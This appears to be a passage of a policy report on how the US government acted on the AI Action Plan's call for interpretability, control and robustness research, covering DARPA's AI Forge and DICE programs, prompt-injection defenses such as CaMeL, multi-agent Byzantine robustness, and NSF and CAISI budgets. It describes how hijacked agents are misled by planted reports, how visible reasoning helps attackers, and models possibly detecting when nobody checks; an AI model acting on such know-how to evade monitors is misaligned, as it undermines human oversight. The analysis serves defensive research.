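Gemini 4 Argon scored 100% or 66%, depending on which model attacked it and for how long. The strongest attacker was Gemini 4 Argon itself, and a weaker one was Gemini 3.6 Flash. Better models are better at both defense and attack, so defenders can't expect general progress in AI to make models withstand attack.

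These figures probably overstate the danger to a finished product. Google DeepMind had switched off the protections that normally surround Gemini, and the target actions were mostly harmless, so a model had less reason to refuse them. Kurakin and colleagues also ran a smaller test with the protections on and a different attacker, which succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 tries.

They also found that robustness can conflict with transparency. Against one attacker, Gemini 4 Argon resisted every attack within 150 tries when its written reasoning was hidden, but 92% of them when the attacker could read it. The reasoning that helps a monitor catch misbehavior can also help an attacker improve an attack, so operators have reason to hide it from outsiders.

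### Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

A different approach is to assume that attackers will sometimes fool the model and to build the surrounding system to limit the harm when they do. The simplest version is a sandbox, which restricts the agent to certain tools. But an agent that needs email for its job can still send a secret to the wrong person.

A more selective design, called CaMeL, separates the trusted instructions that determine the agent's steps from the untrusted material it reads, and checks each action against rules about where the data came from. The officer's request would determine the supply agent's steps, which are to read the road reports, choose a route, and draft the order. A report could supply the name of a closed road, but it couldn't add a step such as forwarding the convoy's schedule to a stranger.

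This requires no access to a model's internals, so the military could use it with closed models. However, *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that CaMeL writes its plans in a restricted form of the programming language Python, and that some features of this form make it hard to prove in advance where information will flow.

The approach also doesn't protect an agent from false information in a report, even though it stops the agent from following orders in one. If an enemy writes that a mined road is clear, the agent may follow its own instructions correctly and still send the convoy down that road. Some useful tasks also require an agent to act on what it reads. For example, an assistant that handles a commander's inbox has to treat some emails as instructions, so somebody must decide which senders it can trust.

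### Groups of agents

Protecting each agent in a group doesn't always protect the group. Peters-Gill, Semler and Bartsch (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, found an attack that worked even though every agent used CaMeL. One agent passed on untrusted data, and the next treated it as a trusted instruction. Their remedy sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels, so that the data stays marked as untrusted.

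On the researchers' benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with each agent protected separately and 0.0% with the new method. The zero score is weak evidence of security, given what happened to the 12 earlier defenses. The design is a better reason for confidence because it blocks a whole route of attack, whatever words the attacker uses.

An enemy may also take over an agent completely. Computer scientists call a component Byzantine if it can fail in any way, including by sending contradictory messages to its partners. Suppose three agents have to agree on whether a convoy should leave, and the subverted one sends "go" to one partner and "stop" to the other. When the two honest agents compare messages, neither can tell whether the subverted agent or its honest partner is misreporting. Classical methods therefore work only if fewer than a third of the components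 are hostile, so a group of seven can tolerate two. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) describes tests that went well past this limit, with one to six hostile agents in groups of seven.

Language-model agents don't fit the classical assumptions well. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) explains that the classical methods rest on the assumptions that components behave the same way each time, so that others can check them, and that the number of hostile components stays fixed. But a language model may answer the same question differently on two occasions without being hostile, and a hijacked agent may pass the attack to its neighbors.

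Seven copies of the same model also share the same weaknesses, so a road report that fools one may fool all seven. Their vote would then add almost no protection. Different models can share weaknesses too, which limits the benefit of mixing them. In Gray Swan's contest, one family of nearly identical attacks worked on nine models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios.

Agents can still protect themselves better than many current systems do. Some methods ask each agent how confident it is and give confident agents more weight, which a hostile agent can easily exploit. In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026), each agent instead judges its neighbors' answers itself and discards the worst. In the experiments, this method preserved honest agents' abilities, while performance collapsed under earlier approaches.

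Judging answers works best when bad answers are easy to recognize. The benchmark *TAMAS* (2025) distinguishes an agent that produces nonsense from one that persuades its partners, and treats the first as easier to detect. An enemy trying to misdirect a convoy would therefore choose an agent that persuades.

### What a credible benchmark needs

DARPA wants AI Forge's robustness benchmarks to give repeatable results. The studies above suggest what else a credible benchmark would have to include.

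Attackers in a robustness test should know how the defense works and be free to change their approach. They should include people, at least for now. On a selected set of cases in Nasr and colleagues' study, the automated attacker succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time. Reports should include how strong the attackers were and how many tries they had, because a single percentage doesn't show either. Evaluators also have to check apparent successes carefully, since the AI models that often grade these tests can be fooled.

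A defense that blocks everything would pass any attack test, so the benchmark must also measure how well the system does its normal job and how often it raises false alarms. Bunzel found that papers on robust image models rarely compare them with an ordinary model, so buyers cannot tell how much worse the robust models perform on normal tasks.

Repeatability is harder to achieve because most research groups keep their adaptive attackers private for fear of misuse. But if they published everything, developers could train against the attacks and the scores would soon mean little. Gray Swan compromises by publishing the test environment, keeping most of the successful attacks private and giving the full set to the British and American government centers. It also repeats the contest with new scenarios. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a newer AI model, lists six rounds between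 late 2025 and August 2026.

Even a very good benchmark can show only that skilled attackers with a known budget failed to compromise an agent, not that the agent is secure. That result is useful if a real attacker has a similar budget.

### What the military could rely on

The military can have guarantees where a task is narrow and the enemy's options are limited. A classifier that reads a sensor could come with a proof that faint interference won't change its answer. The proof wouldn't cover camouflage or decoys, and the classifier would make more mistakes when it isn't under attack.

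For language models and agents, DARPA's guide describes a more modest goal, a defense that "raises the computational and economic cost" for an attacker. Research can probably achieve that. Gemini 3.6 Flash withstood 150 tries by the strongest attacker in 3% of scenarios, and Gemini 4 Argon did so in 87%. An operator who notices and blocks repeated probing can make attacks harder still.

But a hostile state can make far more than 320 attempts, and it may not need to make them on the military's own system. The military buys commercial models, so an enemy can rent the same model and practice in private. The military's version will have different tools, instructions and filters, so some of those attacks should fail. Switching to a less familiar model would be an unreliable defense, because attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5 in Gray Swan's contest also worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the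 time.

The agent's authority therefore matters more than its score. An army could let the supply agent read reports and propose routes, but require an officer to approve each departure. The officer would need to check the route against a source the agent doesn't control, such as recent drone images. Reading the agent's summary wouldn't be enough, because thousands of the successful attacks in the contest left no sign of trouble in the agent's final message.

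## What else did the government do to carry out the call?

The government doesn't appear to have carried out the plan's other two recommendations on interpretability, control and robustness. As of early December 2026, there was no sign of the new National AI R&D Strategic Plan or the hackathon. The White House did include the three fields in its research priorities for one budget year. DARPA also started other programs on reliable AI, though it is hard to tell how much the plan influenced them.

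### The strategic plan

The government had begun work on a new strategic plan before the AI Action Plan called for one in July 2025. It asked the public for ideas in April, and in June CNAS (2025) replied that agencies should fund "high-risk, high-reward projects" on robustness, reliability, interpretability and explainability. CNAS wanted federal money to go to research that companies have no commercial reason to prioritize or publish. The Action Plan's recommendation mainly added that these fields should be a priority.

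The April request was for a 2025 strategic plan, but 2025 seems to have ended without one. The House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a briefing paper for a hearing on January 14, mentions no step after the April request. On August 20, Stan (2026) wrote in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* that OSTP still had to deliver an AI plan, which may be this one.

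The latest edition therefore seems to be the *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update*, which OSTP published under the Biden administration. The update kept the strategies of the 2019 edition and added one on international collaboration.

Outside obstacles can't easily explain the delay in the strategic plan, because it is a document and OSTP leads the work on it. The Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) judged that, by August 27, 2026, the administration had completed seven of the Action Plan's 103 recommendations and partly implemented 54. Work continued on nine, and the public record wasn't enough to verify the other 33. Progress was greatest where an agency only had to issue a document, and weaker where it needed construction, money from Congress or foreign partners.

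In August 2026, OSTP did publish a different strategy, which Congress requires after each National Security Strategy. The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) makes AI and autonomy one of three priority areas for military advantage, along with undersea and space technology. It leaves research budgets to a memorandum that the White House issues each year.

### Two years of research priorities

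The directors of OSTP and the Office of Management and Budget use these annual memoranda to tell agencies which research to favor in their next budget requests. The memoranda don't provide money, but an official who wants to fund a listed subject can cite them.

On September 23, 2025, Vought and Kratsios (2025) released *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Administration Research and Development Budget Priorities*, the first such priorities issued after the plan. They covered fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. The areas of emphasis included "the interpretability, controllability, and steerability of AI systems", as well as adversarial robustness, resilience and security. Vought and Kratsios also asked for better ways to measure AI's reliability.

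This is the best evidence that the plan's call influenced research policy beyond AI Forge. The passage on AI doesn't cite the plan, but it came only two months later and covers all three fields, and OSTP led the work on both documents. The passage also emphasizes new AI architectures and more efficient techniques, without ranking them against reliability.

In January 2026, OSTP summarized the memorandum in the White House's *Trump Administration Science & Technology Highlights* (2026), a review of the year's achievements, but left out interpretability, control and robustness. According to the summary, agencies were to invest in novel AI paradigms, computing architecture and the use of AI to speed up science.

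The next memorandum, dated July 21, 2026, also left them out. Kratsios and Vought (2026), in *Ushering in a New Golden Age of American Innovation*, used the word "control" for branches of mathematics and engineering, not for keeping AI within human intent. Their main AI priority for fiscal 2028 was the Genesis Mission, a program to use AI to double the productivity of American research within a decade.

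The omission doesn't require agencies to stop existing work. Kratsios and Vought organized much of the new list by scientific discipline and asked for more foundational research in mathematics and computer science. They also favored work that "industry is unlikely to pursue on its own," which is the reason DARPA gives for AI Forge. An agency could defend an interpretability project on those grounds.

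But it would have to make that argument itself, whereas a year earlier it could have pointed to the word "interpretability" in the memorandum. A skeptical budget official could also use the industry test to argue against the project, since Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all study interpretability. Kratsios and Vought wrote that the Genesis Mission should avoid crowding areas of AI research that already have plenty of private money.

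The Genesis Mission may create a need for reliability research. Kratsios and Vought want AI systems that form hypotheses, run experiments and interpret the results in automated laboratories. The people running these laboratories will have to know when not to trust the AI. AI Forge's second-cycle challenge on autonomous research addresses that problem, but the memorandum doesn't link the mission to reliability research.

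Kratsios and Vought also recommended awards of five years or more for ambitious research, with all the money committed in the first year, and small "fast grants" for exploratory work, with decisions in under a month. AI Forge fits neither model, since its projects last only a year and it still had not publicly announced any winners three months after the first round closed.

### The hackathon

No agency appears to have announced the hackathon, and the Wilson Center's review doesn't mention it. It had no lead agency, so no official had to explain why it hadn't happened. The departments could have held a closed event for military systems, but the plan invited academics, who would probably have talked about it.

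Two other events are easy to mistake for it. One is the Presidential AI Challenge, which Trump created by executive order in April 2025 to showcase the work of students and teachers, not to find flaws in AI systems. NSF opened applications for it in August, a month after the plan came out.

Gray Swan's contest on hijacking AI agents is much closer to what the plan called for, and CAISI took part in the work. But Gray Swan is a private company, and there is no sign that the contest was part of the plan. It also covered only security, one of the four qualities participants were supposed to test under the plan.

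In the contest, Gray Swan tested commercial models in simulated jobs. At an official hackathon, the Department of War could have let participants attack the versions its own staff use, with the same filters, tools and instructions. The results would have been more useful to the department than another score for the underlying model.

### CLARA

AI Forge can be traced to the plan because DARPA (2026) quoted the plan's recommendation in its guide for researchers and gave the page number. Government documents rarely show what caused a program, and DARPA's other new programs have a weaker connection to the plan.

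In February 2026, DARPA launched CLARA, which combines machine learning with automated reasoning so that people can check the system's conclusions. Automated reasoning software applies written rules one step at a time. For example, a neural network might identify a crater on a road in a drone photograph. The reasoning software would then apply a rule that heavy trucks can't cross craters and conclude that the convoy needs another route. An officer could check each step.

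The check covers the reasoning but not the network's interpretation of the photograph. If the network overlooks the crater, the software will reason correctly from a false premise. The approach also needs rules that somebody can write down, which is feasible for truck weights but much harder for judging whether a crowd is hostile.

Before CLARA, DARPA had already used its ANSR program to solicit systems that combine learning with logical rules. CLARA fits the plan's goal of predictable AI, but DARPA could well have started it without the plan.

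### DICE

DARPA posted its solicitation for DICE, short for Decentralized Artificial Intelligence through Controlled Emergence, nine days after it announced AI Forge. The aim is to build large groups of AI agents that organize themselves without a central coordinator. In most current groups, one agent or script assigns tasks and combines the answers. An enemy who disables or deceives that coordinator can disrupt the whole group.

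DARPA suggests an auction as one alternative. An agent that receives a mission bids for the part it can do and passes the rest to its neighbors. If the agent planning a convoy's route fails, the others auction its task again and continue their own.

The program is to run for three years, with groups growing from 500 agents in the first phase to 5,000 and then 100,000. If every agent sent a message to every other, 500 agents would exchange about 250,000 messages, and 100,000 agents about 10 billion. DARPA therefore wants the number of messages, by the last phase, to grow only in proportion to the number of agents.

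The part closest to the plan's call is about keeping each agent in its assigned role. DARPA wants agents to stay in role under attack for 1,000 steps of reasoning in the second phase and 10,000 in the third. Small risks add up quickly over so many steps. Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance of drifting from its role at each step, independently of the others, and never recovers. The chance that it is still in role after n steps is

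0.999ⁿ

which is about 37% after 1,000 steps and 0.005% after 10,000. To have a 95% chance of lasting 10,000 steps, it could drift no more than about once in 195,000 steps.

For models whose internals are accessible, DARPA describes a method called activation steering. Researchers record the model's activations for the same question and answer twice, once with the role assigned and once without it. The difference is a "role vector":

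v = a(with role) − a(without role)

While the agent works, a controller adds a multiple of this vector to its current activations:

a′ = a + αv

α sets how hard the controller pushes the agent. If it is too small, the agent may still drift, and if it is too large, the agent may become rigid or behave strangely. In *AuditBench*, pushing models towards honesty made them confess to faults they didn't have. DARPA therefore requires a balance between loyalty to the role and "cognitive agility," the ability to form new plans when conditions change.

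For closed models, DARPA suggests editing the agent's memory, restricting its tools, or designing incentives that make cooperation its best choice. It argues that models with better reasoning respond more readily to incentives. But a model that reasons well about rewards may also work out when nobody is checking. DARPA acknowledges that models' growing self-awareness has raised fears of agents going rogue, and proposes using that self-awareness to control them.

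DARPA also asks how to measure whether an agent is coherent. One suggestion starts from a standard formula:

average squared error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the agent's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter. DARPA would measure incoherence as variance divided by total error.

Suppose a convoy needs 100 trucks. One agent always asks for 110, so its bias is 10, its variance is 0 and its error is 100. Another asks for 90 half the time and 110 the other half, so its bias is 0, its variance is 100 and its error is also 100. The first agent scores 0 for incoherence and the second scores 1. An officer could correct the first agent's requests by subtracting 10 trucks, but wouldn't know whether to add or subtract trucks from the second's.

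The measure can't fully test control, because an agent hijacked by an enemy could pursue the enemy's goal consistently and still score as perfectly coherent. DARPA would need a separate test of whether the agent is pursuing the right goal, and it does ask applicants how their systems would detect and correct departures from the mission.

Other limits make the problem easier than it would be in a real battle. In the work on roles, attackers may only manipulate the information agents receive, which excludes models poisoned during training. An agent can also pass by detecting a suspicious message and not acting on it. In the field, an enemy could exploit that caution by sending suspicious messages to every agent until the group stopped working.

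DARPA doesn't mention the AI Action Plan in its account of DICE's goals and background. It cites recent "breakthroughs in mechanistic interpretability" as a reason to think that controllers can monitor and shape a model's reasoning while it runs. Less than a year earlier, the White House was still calling for such breakthroughs. DARPA's view is much more optimistic than recent audit results justify.

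DICE is mainly a program to make military AI more capable, though it can succeed only if that AI is reliable. DARPA wants groups of agents that can carry out long missions "without a human explicitly directing every action." If it works, commanders will have to predict the behavior of 100,000 interacting agents instead of one. The research is still valuable, since companies are already building groups of agents and Joe O'Brien of IAPS had asked for work on how they interact. Unlike AI Forge, DICE has numerical targets and gives teams enough time to recover from a failed first attempt.

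Proposals were due on August 25, 2026. If DARPA takes as long to make awards as it did for SABER, the work will start around May 2027 and end in 2030.

### NSF and CAISI

NSF's large new initiatives mostly serve other parts of the plan. The Wilson Center lists a $400 million network of automated laboratories that scientists can operate remotely, and testbeds for AI in fields such as farming, transport and disaster response. These may show where AI fails in practice, but their main purpose isn't to explain or control models.

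After the plan's release, NSF and the chipmaker Nvidia announced $152 million for the Allen Institute for AI to build fully open models for science. This could indirectly help interpretability researchers by giving them more models to examine. NSF had almost certainly planned the project before July 2025, since its chief of staff promised language-model infrastructure for science in his first statement on the plan.

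CAISI has concentrated on testing. By August 2026, it had published evaluations of two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. It and Britain's AI Security Institute had also published a preliminary joint assessment of the hacking abilities of a third, Kimi K3. This work covers some of the most capable models, but it carries out the plan's separate recommendations on evaluation. The Wilson Center found no public record of how agencies use the results when they buy or deploy AI.

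### Congress

The House Science Committee took up the plan on January 14, 2026, partly to prepare for renewing the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, the law that coordinates federal AI research. In their briefing paper, committee staff restated the call for research on interpretability, control and robustness but left out the recommendation that DARPA lead a program. They described control as "ensuring AI systems remain in human control," a plainer definition than anything in the plan.

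Kratsios was the only witness. In his prepared statement, *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (Kratsios, 2026), he said the administration had "moved from strategy to execution" and named three priorities: energy dominance, exports of American technology and removing barriers to innovation. He didn't mention interpretability, control or robustness, although AI Forge's workshop with eight AI companies took place that same month.

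Kratsios came closer to the subject when he answered questions. According to Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2026), Representative Suhas Subramanyam asked how the government should support work on AI's risks. Kratsios said that NIST and CAISI should develop better ways to measure models, so that people can trust the ones they use. He later told Representative Sarah McBride that there was "an unfortunate overemphasis on the evaluation of a small handful of frontier models." He argued that most businesses will use models adapted to a particular job with data that the frontier models never had.

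He has a point about where testing is scarce, since a hospital that adapts a model to its own records can't rely on the original model's test score. But the adapted model may inherit the original's weaknesses, including any backdoor, so research on a few widely used models can protect many users. This research also matters more for the military, which wants the newest frontier models within 30 days of release.

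Members mostly promoted bills about institutions and information. The CREATE AI Act would make the National AI Research Resource permanent, giving academics more computing power for this and many other kinds of research. McBride and the subcommittee's chairman, Jay Obernolte, had introduced the READ AI Models Act to standardize the documents that describe a model's performance and risks. McBride compared these documents to nutrition labels. Companies would use them voluntarily, so buyers could compare only the models whose developers took part.

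Obernolte was also preparing the Great American AI Act, which would establish CAISI in law. He argued that it was unhealthy for every new administration to create its own agency for a long-term job that needs continuity. Kratsios called the center "a very important part of the larger AI agenda" but didn't say whether Congress should make it permanent, and within nine months the administration had renamed it again.

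## Did money and staff follow?

Some money has probably followed the plan, but no agency seems to have published a total. A rough estimate puts AI Forge's projects at $15 million to $30 million a year, which is small compared with overall government spending on AI research. There is even less evidence of new staff.

### From a request to a payment

Federal money reaches a laboratory in several steps, and a news story about "funding" can refer to any of them. The president sends Congress a budget request, which is only a proposal. Congress then passes an appropriation, a law that lets an agency commit up to a certain amount. The agency obligates the money when it signs a binding agreement, such as a contract. An award names the team that will do the work, and the government spends the money when it pays the team's bills.

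AI Forge adds a step because Riverside Research, a nonprofit, handles the contracts between DARPA and the universities. DARPA could obligate money to Riverside months before any professor wins a project. If a project started in January 2027, the university would bill over the following year, and the last payment might come in 2028.

Money can also be delayed before agencies spend it. CNSF (2026), a coalition that lobbies for NSF's budget, urged Congress to certify that the agency's 2026 funds were "fully obligated and spent as directed." NIST faces an extra check because the executive branch reviews its spending plan, as Gates and Szakal (2026) explained to the agency's advisers in *NIST Budget Update*.

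NSF's main research account received $7.18 billion in both fiscal 2024 and fiscal 2025. Yet the number of grants NSF made fell 21% in 2025, to 8,377, according to AIMBE (2026), a medical engineering institute. An agency can make fewer grants without leaving money unspent, for example by paying for every year of a grant at the start, but young researchers still have fewer new projects to choose from.

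### What the records show about AI Forge

Neither DARPA's announcement of AI Forge nor its program page gives a budget. The agency's fiscal 2026 request went to Congress before the plan appeared, so it couldn't have reflected the plan's call. The request did include a new $360.5 million line for basic research, according to HigherGov's *Emerging Opportunities*. Unclassified university research would fit under that line, but nothing clearly links it to AI Forge. Each of DARPA's budget lines covers many projects, so the agency can often start a small program without asking Congress for it by name.

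The value of DARPA's agreement with Riverside Research would be the most useful missing figure because it would limit what the nonprofit could pay universities, though it would also include the nonprofit's own costs. Someone must also pay for the program's website, where GovSignals handles submissions, evaluation and project management. GovSignals doesn't publish a value for either arrangement.

NSF developed AI Forge jointly with DARPA but doesn't appear to have announced a financial contribution. It could be providing reviewers and staff time instead.

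NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) provides the clearest link between the plan and a budget. In it, NSF cites the AI Action Plan and promises to support "interpretability, control and robustness of AI-based decision-making." This is stronger evidence than a press release because an agency has to defend its request before Congress. But the phrase is one of about a dozen items in a list that includes computer vision and robotics, and NSF gave no dollar amount for it. New money for NSF's AI institutes would go to AI for science and to the overlap between AI and quantum research.

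The chapter doesn't mention AI Forge, which the two agencies announced two months later.

Funding amounts are public for other parts of the plan, such as NSF's automated laboratories and open AI models. For AI Forge, the public can see how much one project may cost, but not how many projects there will be or whether DARPA has funded any.

### Proposed cuts and real ones

The administration has twice asked Congress to cut NSF's budget by more than half. For fiscal 2026 it requested $3.9 billion, and Congress provided $8.75 billion. This table gives the figures since then, in millions of dollars. It excludes money for an Antarctic research ship in NSF's request and for projects that members of Congress added to NIST's budget.

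| Fiscal year and stage | NSF | NIST |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, enacted | 8,826 | 1,157 |
| 2026, enacted | 8,750 | 1,184 |
| 2027, requested | 3,963 | 854 |
| 2027, House bill | about 7,000 | 1,025 |

Only the first two rows are law. The House bill would cut NSF's budget by about 20%, according to COSSA's *FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Analysis* (May 2026). The White House wanted a much larger cut.

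NSF's 2027 budget request would cut AI less than most of the agency's other work. NSF planned to spend $965 million on AI in fiscal 2025 and requested $655 million for 2027, a cut of 32%. AI's share of the agency's annual budget would still rise from 11% to 17%. On its website, NSF gives a figure of over $700 million a year for AI, without specifying the year.

All these figures cover far more than the three fields in the plan's entry. They include school programs, computing facilities and the use of AI in farming, and NSF warns that they may overlap with its totals for other subjects. Nobody can calculate NSF's spending on interpretability from them.

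The same request would be harder on the researchers AI Forge depends on. NSF's computing directorate, which funds much of the country's academic computer science, would lose 63% of its budget. Under the request, NSF expected to fund 7% of research proposals in 2027, down from 18% in 2025. The number of graduate students paid from its grants would fall from about 40,200 to 13,000.

These are estimates for a budget that Congress may well reject again. They matter because students on one-year Project Ventures will need other money to finish their doctorates, and an NSF grant is the obvious source.

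### More money for testing

By contrast, the administration wanted to raise CAISI's budget from $11.0 million to $28.0 million in fiscal 2027, according to Gates and Szakal, while cutting NIST's laboratory programs as a whole by 14%. Requesting a 155% increase in a year of cuts shows a serious commitment to the center's work.

Congress had already directed NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI research and measurement in fiscal 2026. Up to $10 million was for expanding that work through CAISI, Federal Budget IQ reported. The $10 million was a maximum, so NIST could have given the center less and still complied.

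Little of this money seems meant for interpretability. Gates and Szakal wrote that the increase would pay for testing commercial AI, studying cyber, chemical and biological threats, and analyzing Chinese models. In a March presentation, NIST (2026) listed five aims for the center, including wider adoption of American AI and tracking competition with China. Of the five, support for "secure deployment" was closest to the plan's entry on interpretability and robustness. The increase would mainly fund the plan's separate recommendations on evaluation, although better tests would also help AI Forge judge its results.

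### What AI Forge might cost

GovSignals gives a cap of $1.5 million per project in the first cycle and expects a new call about every six months. The number of winners is unknown. If the council picks five to ten projects each time, and each costs the full amount, a cycle comes to

5 × $1.5 million = $7.5 million

10 × $1.5 million = $15 million

Two cycles a year would cost $15 million to $30 million.

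The figure of five to ten winners is an assumption, and it is probably too high. In its June request for information, DARPA said it expected "several" awards a year, which probably means fewer than 20. Six awards a year would cost at most $9 million. But DARPA has also advertised projects of $3 million or more, and a return to that size would double the estimate.

The estimate leaves out computing and administration. If AI companies donate access to their models, the research will be worth more than the government spends on it. If DARPA buys that access, the cost could be well above $30 million.

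This table compares the estimate with other funding. The amounts aren't adjusted for inflation.

| Funding | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| AI Forge (estimate) | $15–30 million a year | 10 to 20 projects, without computing |
| DARPA's explainable AI and Assured Autonomy programs | $51.7 million | Combined request for fiscal 2020 |
| NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program | about $20 million | Planned total from 2023, partly from philanthropists |
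| CAISI | $11.0 million | The whole center in fiscal 2026 |
| NSF's AI spending | $965 million | Research, education and infrastructure in fiscal 2025 |

Even the upper estimate is about 3% of NSF's AI spending. It is also less than DARPA wanted for two reliability programs in 2020, before ChatGPT and the White House's call for breakthroughs. DARPA has other current programs in this area, including AI Quantified and SABER, but it presents AI Forge as its answer to the plan.

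AI Forge looks larger when compared with philanthropic funding. In one year it could spend about as much as NSF and its donors planned to spend on the entire Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program. Its cap per project is also higher than the one Schmidt Sciences set for interpretability research.

Companies are harder to compare because they rarely publish what they spend on one research field. If each interpretability researcher costs $1 million in pay and computing, a company with 30 of them would match AI Forge's upper estimate.

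### Who does the work?

Matthew Marge manages AI Forge at DARPA, where managers often run several programs at once. Neither DARPA nor NSF seems to have published a list of other staff assigned to the program. Riverside Research and GovSignals do much of the administration, so the government may have needed few new people to start it.

The plan recommended that agencies including NIST, CAISI and the Defense Department prioritize hiring leading AI researchers. By December 2025, CAISI was looking for experts to "help us deliver on America's AI Action Plan," according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*. The center offered federal jobs, guest positions and work with nonprofits.

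NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, updated on September 30, 2026, lists six teams, none of which was hiring. The center may have filled its jobs or been waiting for money. No team specializes in interpretability. The agent security team comes closest to AI Forge's subject, since it studies hijacked agents and poisoned training data and attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses.

The center doesn't appear to publish its headcount, but its budget gives a rough upper limit. If each employee costs $250,000 a year with benefits and office space, $11.0 million would pay for 44 people and leave nothing for computing. The requested $28.0 million would pay for 112.

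The center's staff is small, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes it as having some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. Transformer's sources said in July that testing and research were continuing as before. The Institute for Progress is more worried about capacity. It argues that officials can't get answers to basic questions, such as whether AI systems already running on classified networks have exploitable flaws, because "no one is resourced enough" to find out.

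The center's leadership has been unstable. In April 2026 the administration dropped a plan to appoint a former Anthropic researcher as director, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). Chris Fall took the job that month and resigned in July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes a Commerce official saying his appointment was always meant to be temporary. Arvind Raman, who had started as NIST's director three weeks earlier, became acting head. Commerce promised a new director within weeks, but there was no clear sign of one by early December.

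In October the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which summarized a report by The Information. They would answer to Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the center.

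The move could give the officials more influence over policy. But losing three senior people would hurt an office of a few dozen, and AI Forge relies on the center for its contacts with AI companies. A company is more likely to let outsiders study a closed model if it has dealt with the same officials for years.

For fiscal 2026, Congress rejected the proposed cut to NSF's research funding but accepted the one to its staff and operations. The staff and operations account fell 21%, from $448 million to the $355 million the administration had requested, while NSF's total budget stayed almost the same. NSF had also moved to a smaller headquarters, so some of the saving may be in running costs rather than jobs.

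There is no public sign that any agency hired people specifically for AI Forge. Existing staff and outside organizations seem to have taken it on. They may be enough to run a competition, but judging the results takes specialists. If an expert needs two weeks to examine a finished project and repeat its main experiment, twenty projects would take 40 weeks, most of one person's working year. Hiring that person for $250,000 would add less than 2% to the cost of the projects.

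### Can a small program steer a field?

The best argument for AI Forge's size is that researchers follow interesting problems and good equipment as well as money. DARPA attracted researchers this way in 2005, when it offered $2 million to the team whose driverless car finished a desert course fastest. Five vehicles finished, whereas none had the year before, and some of the engineers later helped start Google's self-driving car project. Companies went on to invest far more in driverless cars than DARPA had offered as a prize.

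AI Forge has some of the same advantages. A project funded at the cap receives nearly eight times as much per year as the average NSF research grant provided in fiscal 2025 (about $192,000). Free access to frontier models could attract researchers who would otherwise work on smaller models. If companies continue the successful projects, as DARPA hopes, federal money will pay only for the riskiest stage.

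But anyone watching the race could tell whether a car had finished. AI Forge's published challenges have no equally clear sign of success, so companies will find it harder to tell which results deserve further investment. The race also had a public winner within hours, while AI Forge hasn't publicly awarded any prizes, so its prizes can't attract many researchers.

AI Forge is arguably too small, given that the White House called for investment in "breakthroughs" and tied them to national security. NSF requested $231 million for quantum research in fiscal 2027, at least seven times the estimate for AI Forge, even in a budget it described as constrained. The administration also proposed cuts that would leave AI Forge's researchers with far fewer places to go after their year ends.

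The total is probably a less serious problem than the lack of money for a second year. If the council funded the three best projects from each year for two more years, it would eventually be supporting six extra projects at a time. At $1.5 million per project per year, that would cost $9 million a year, less than 1% of what NSF planned to spend on AI in 2025.
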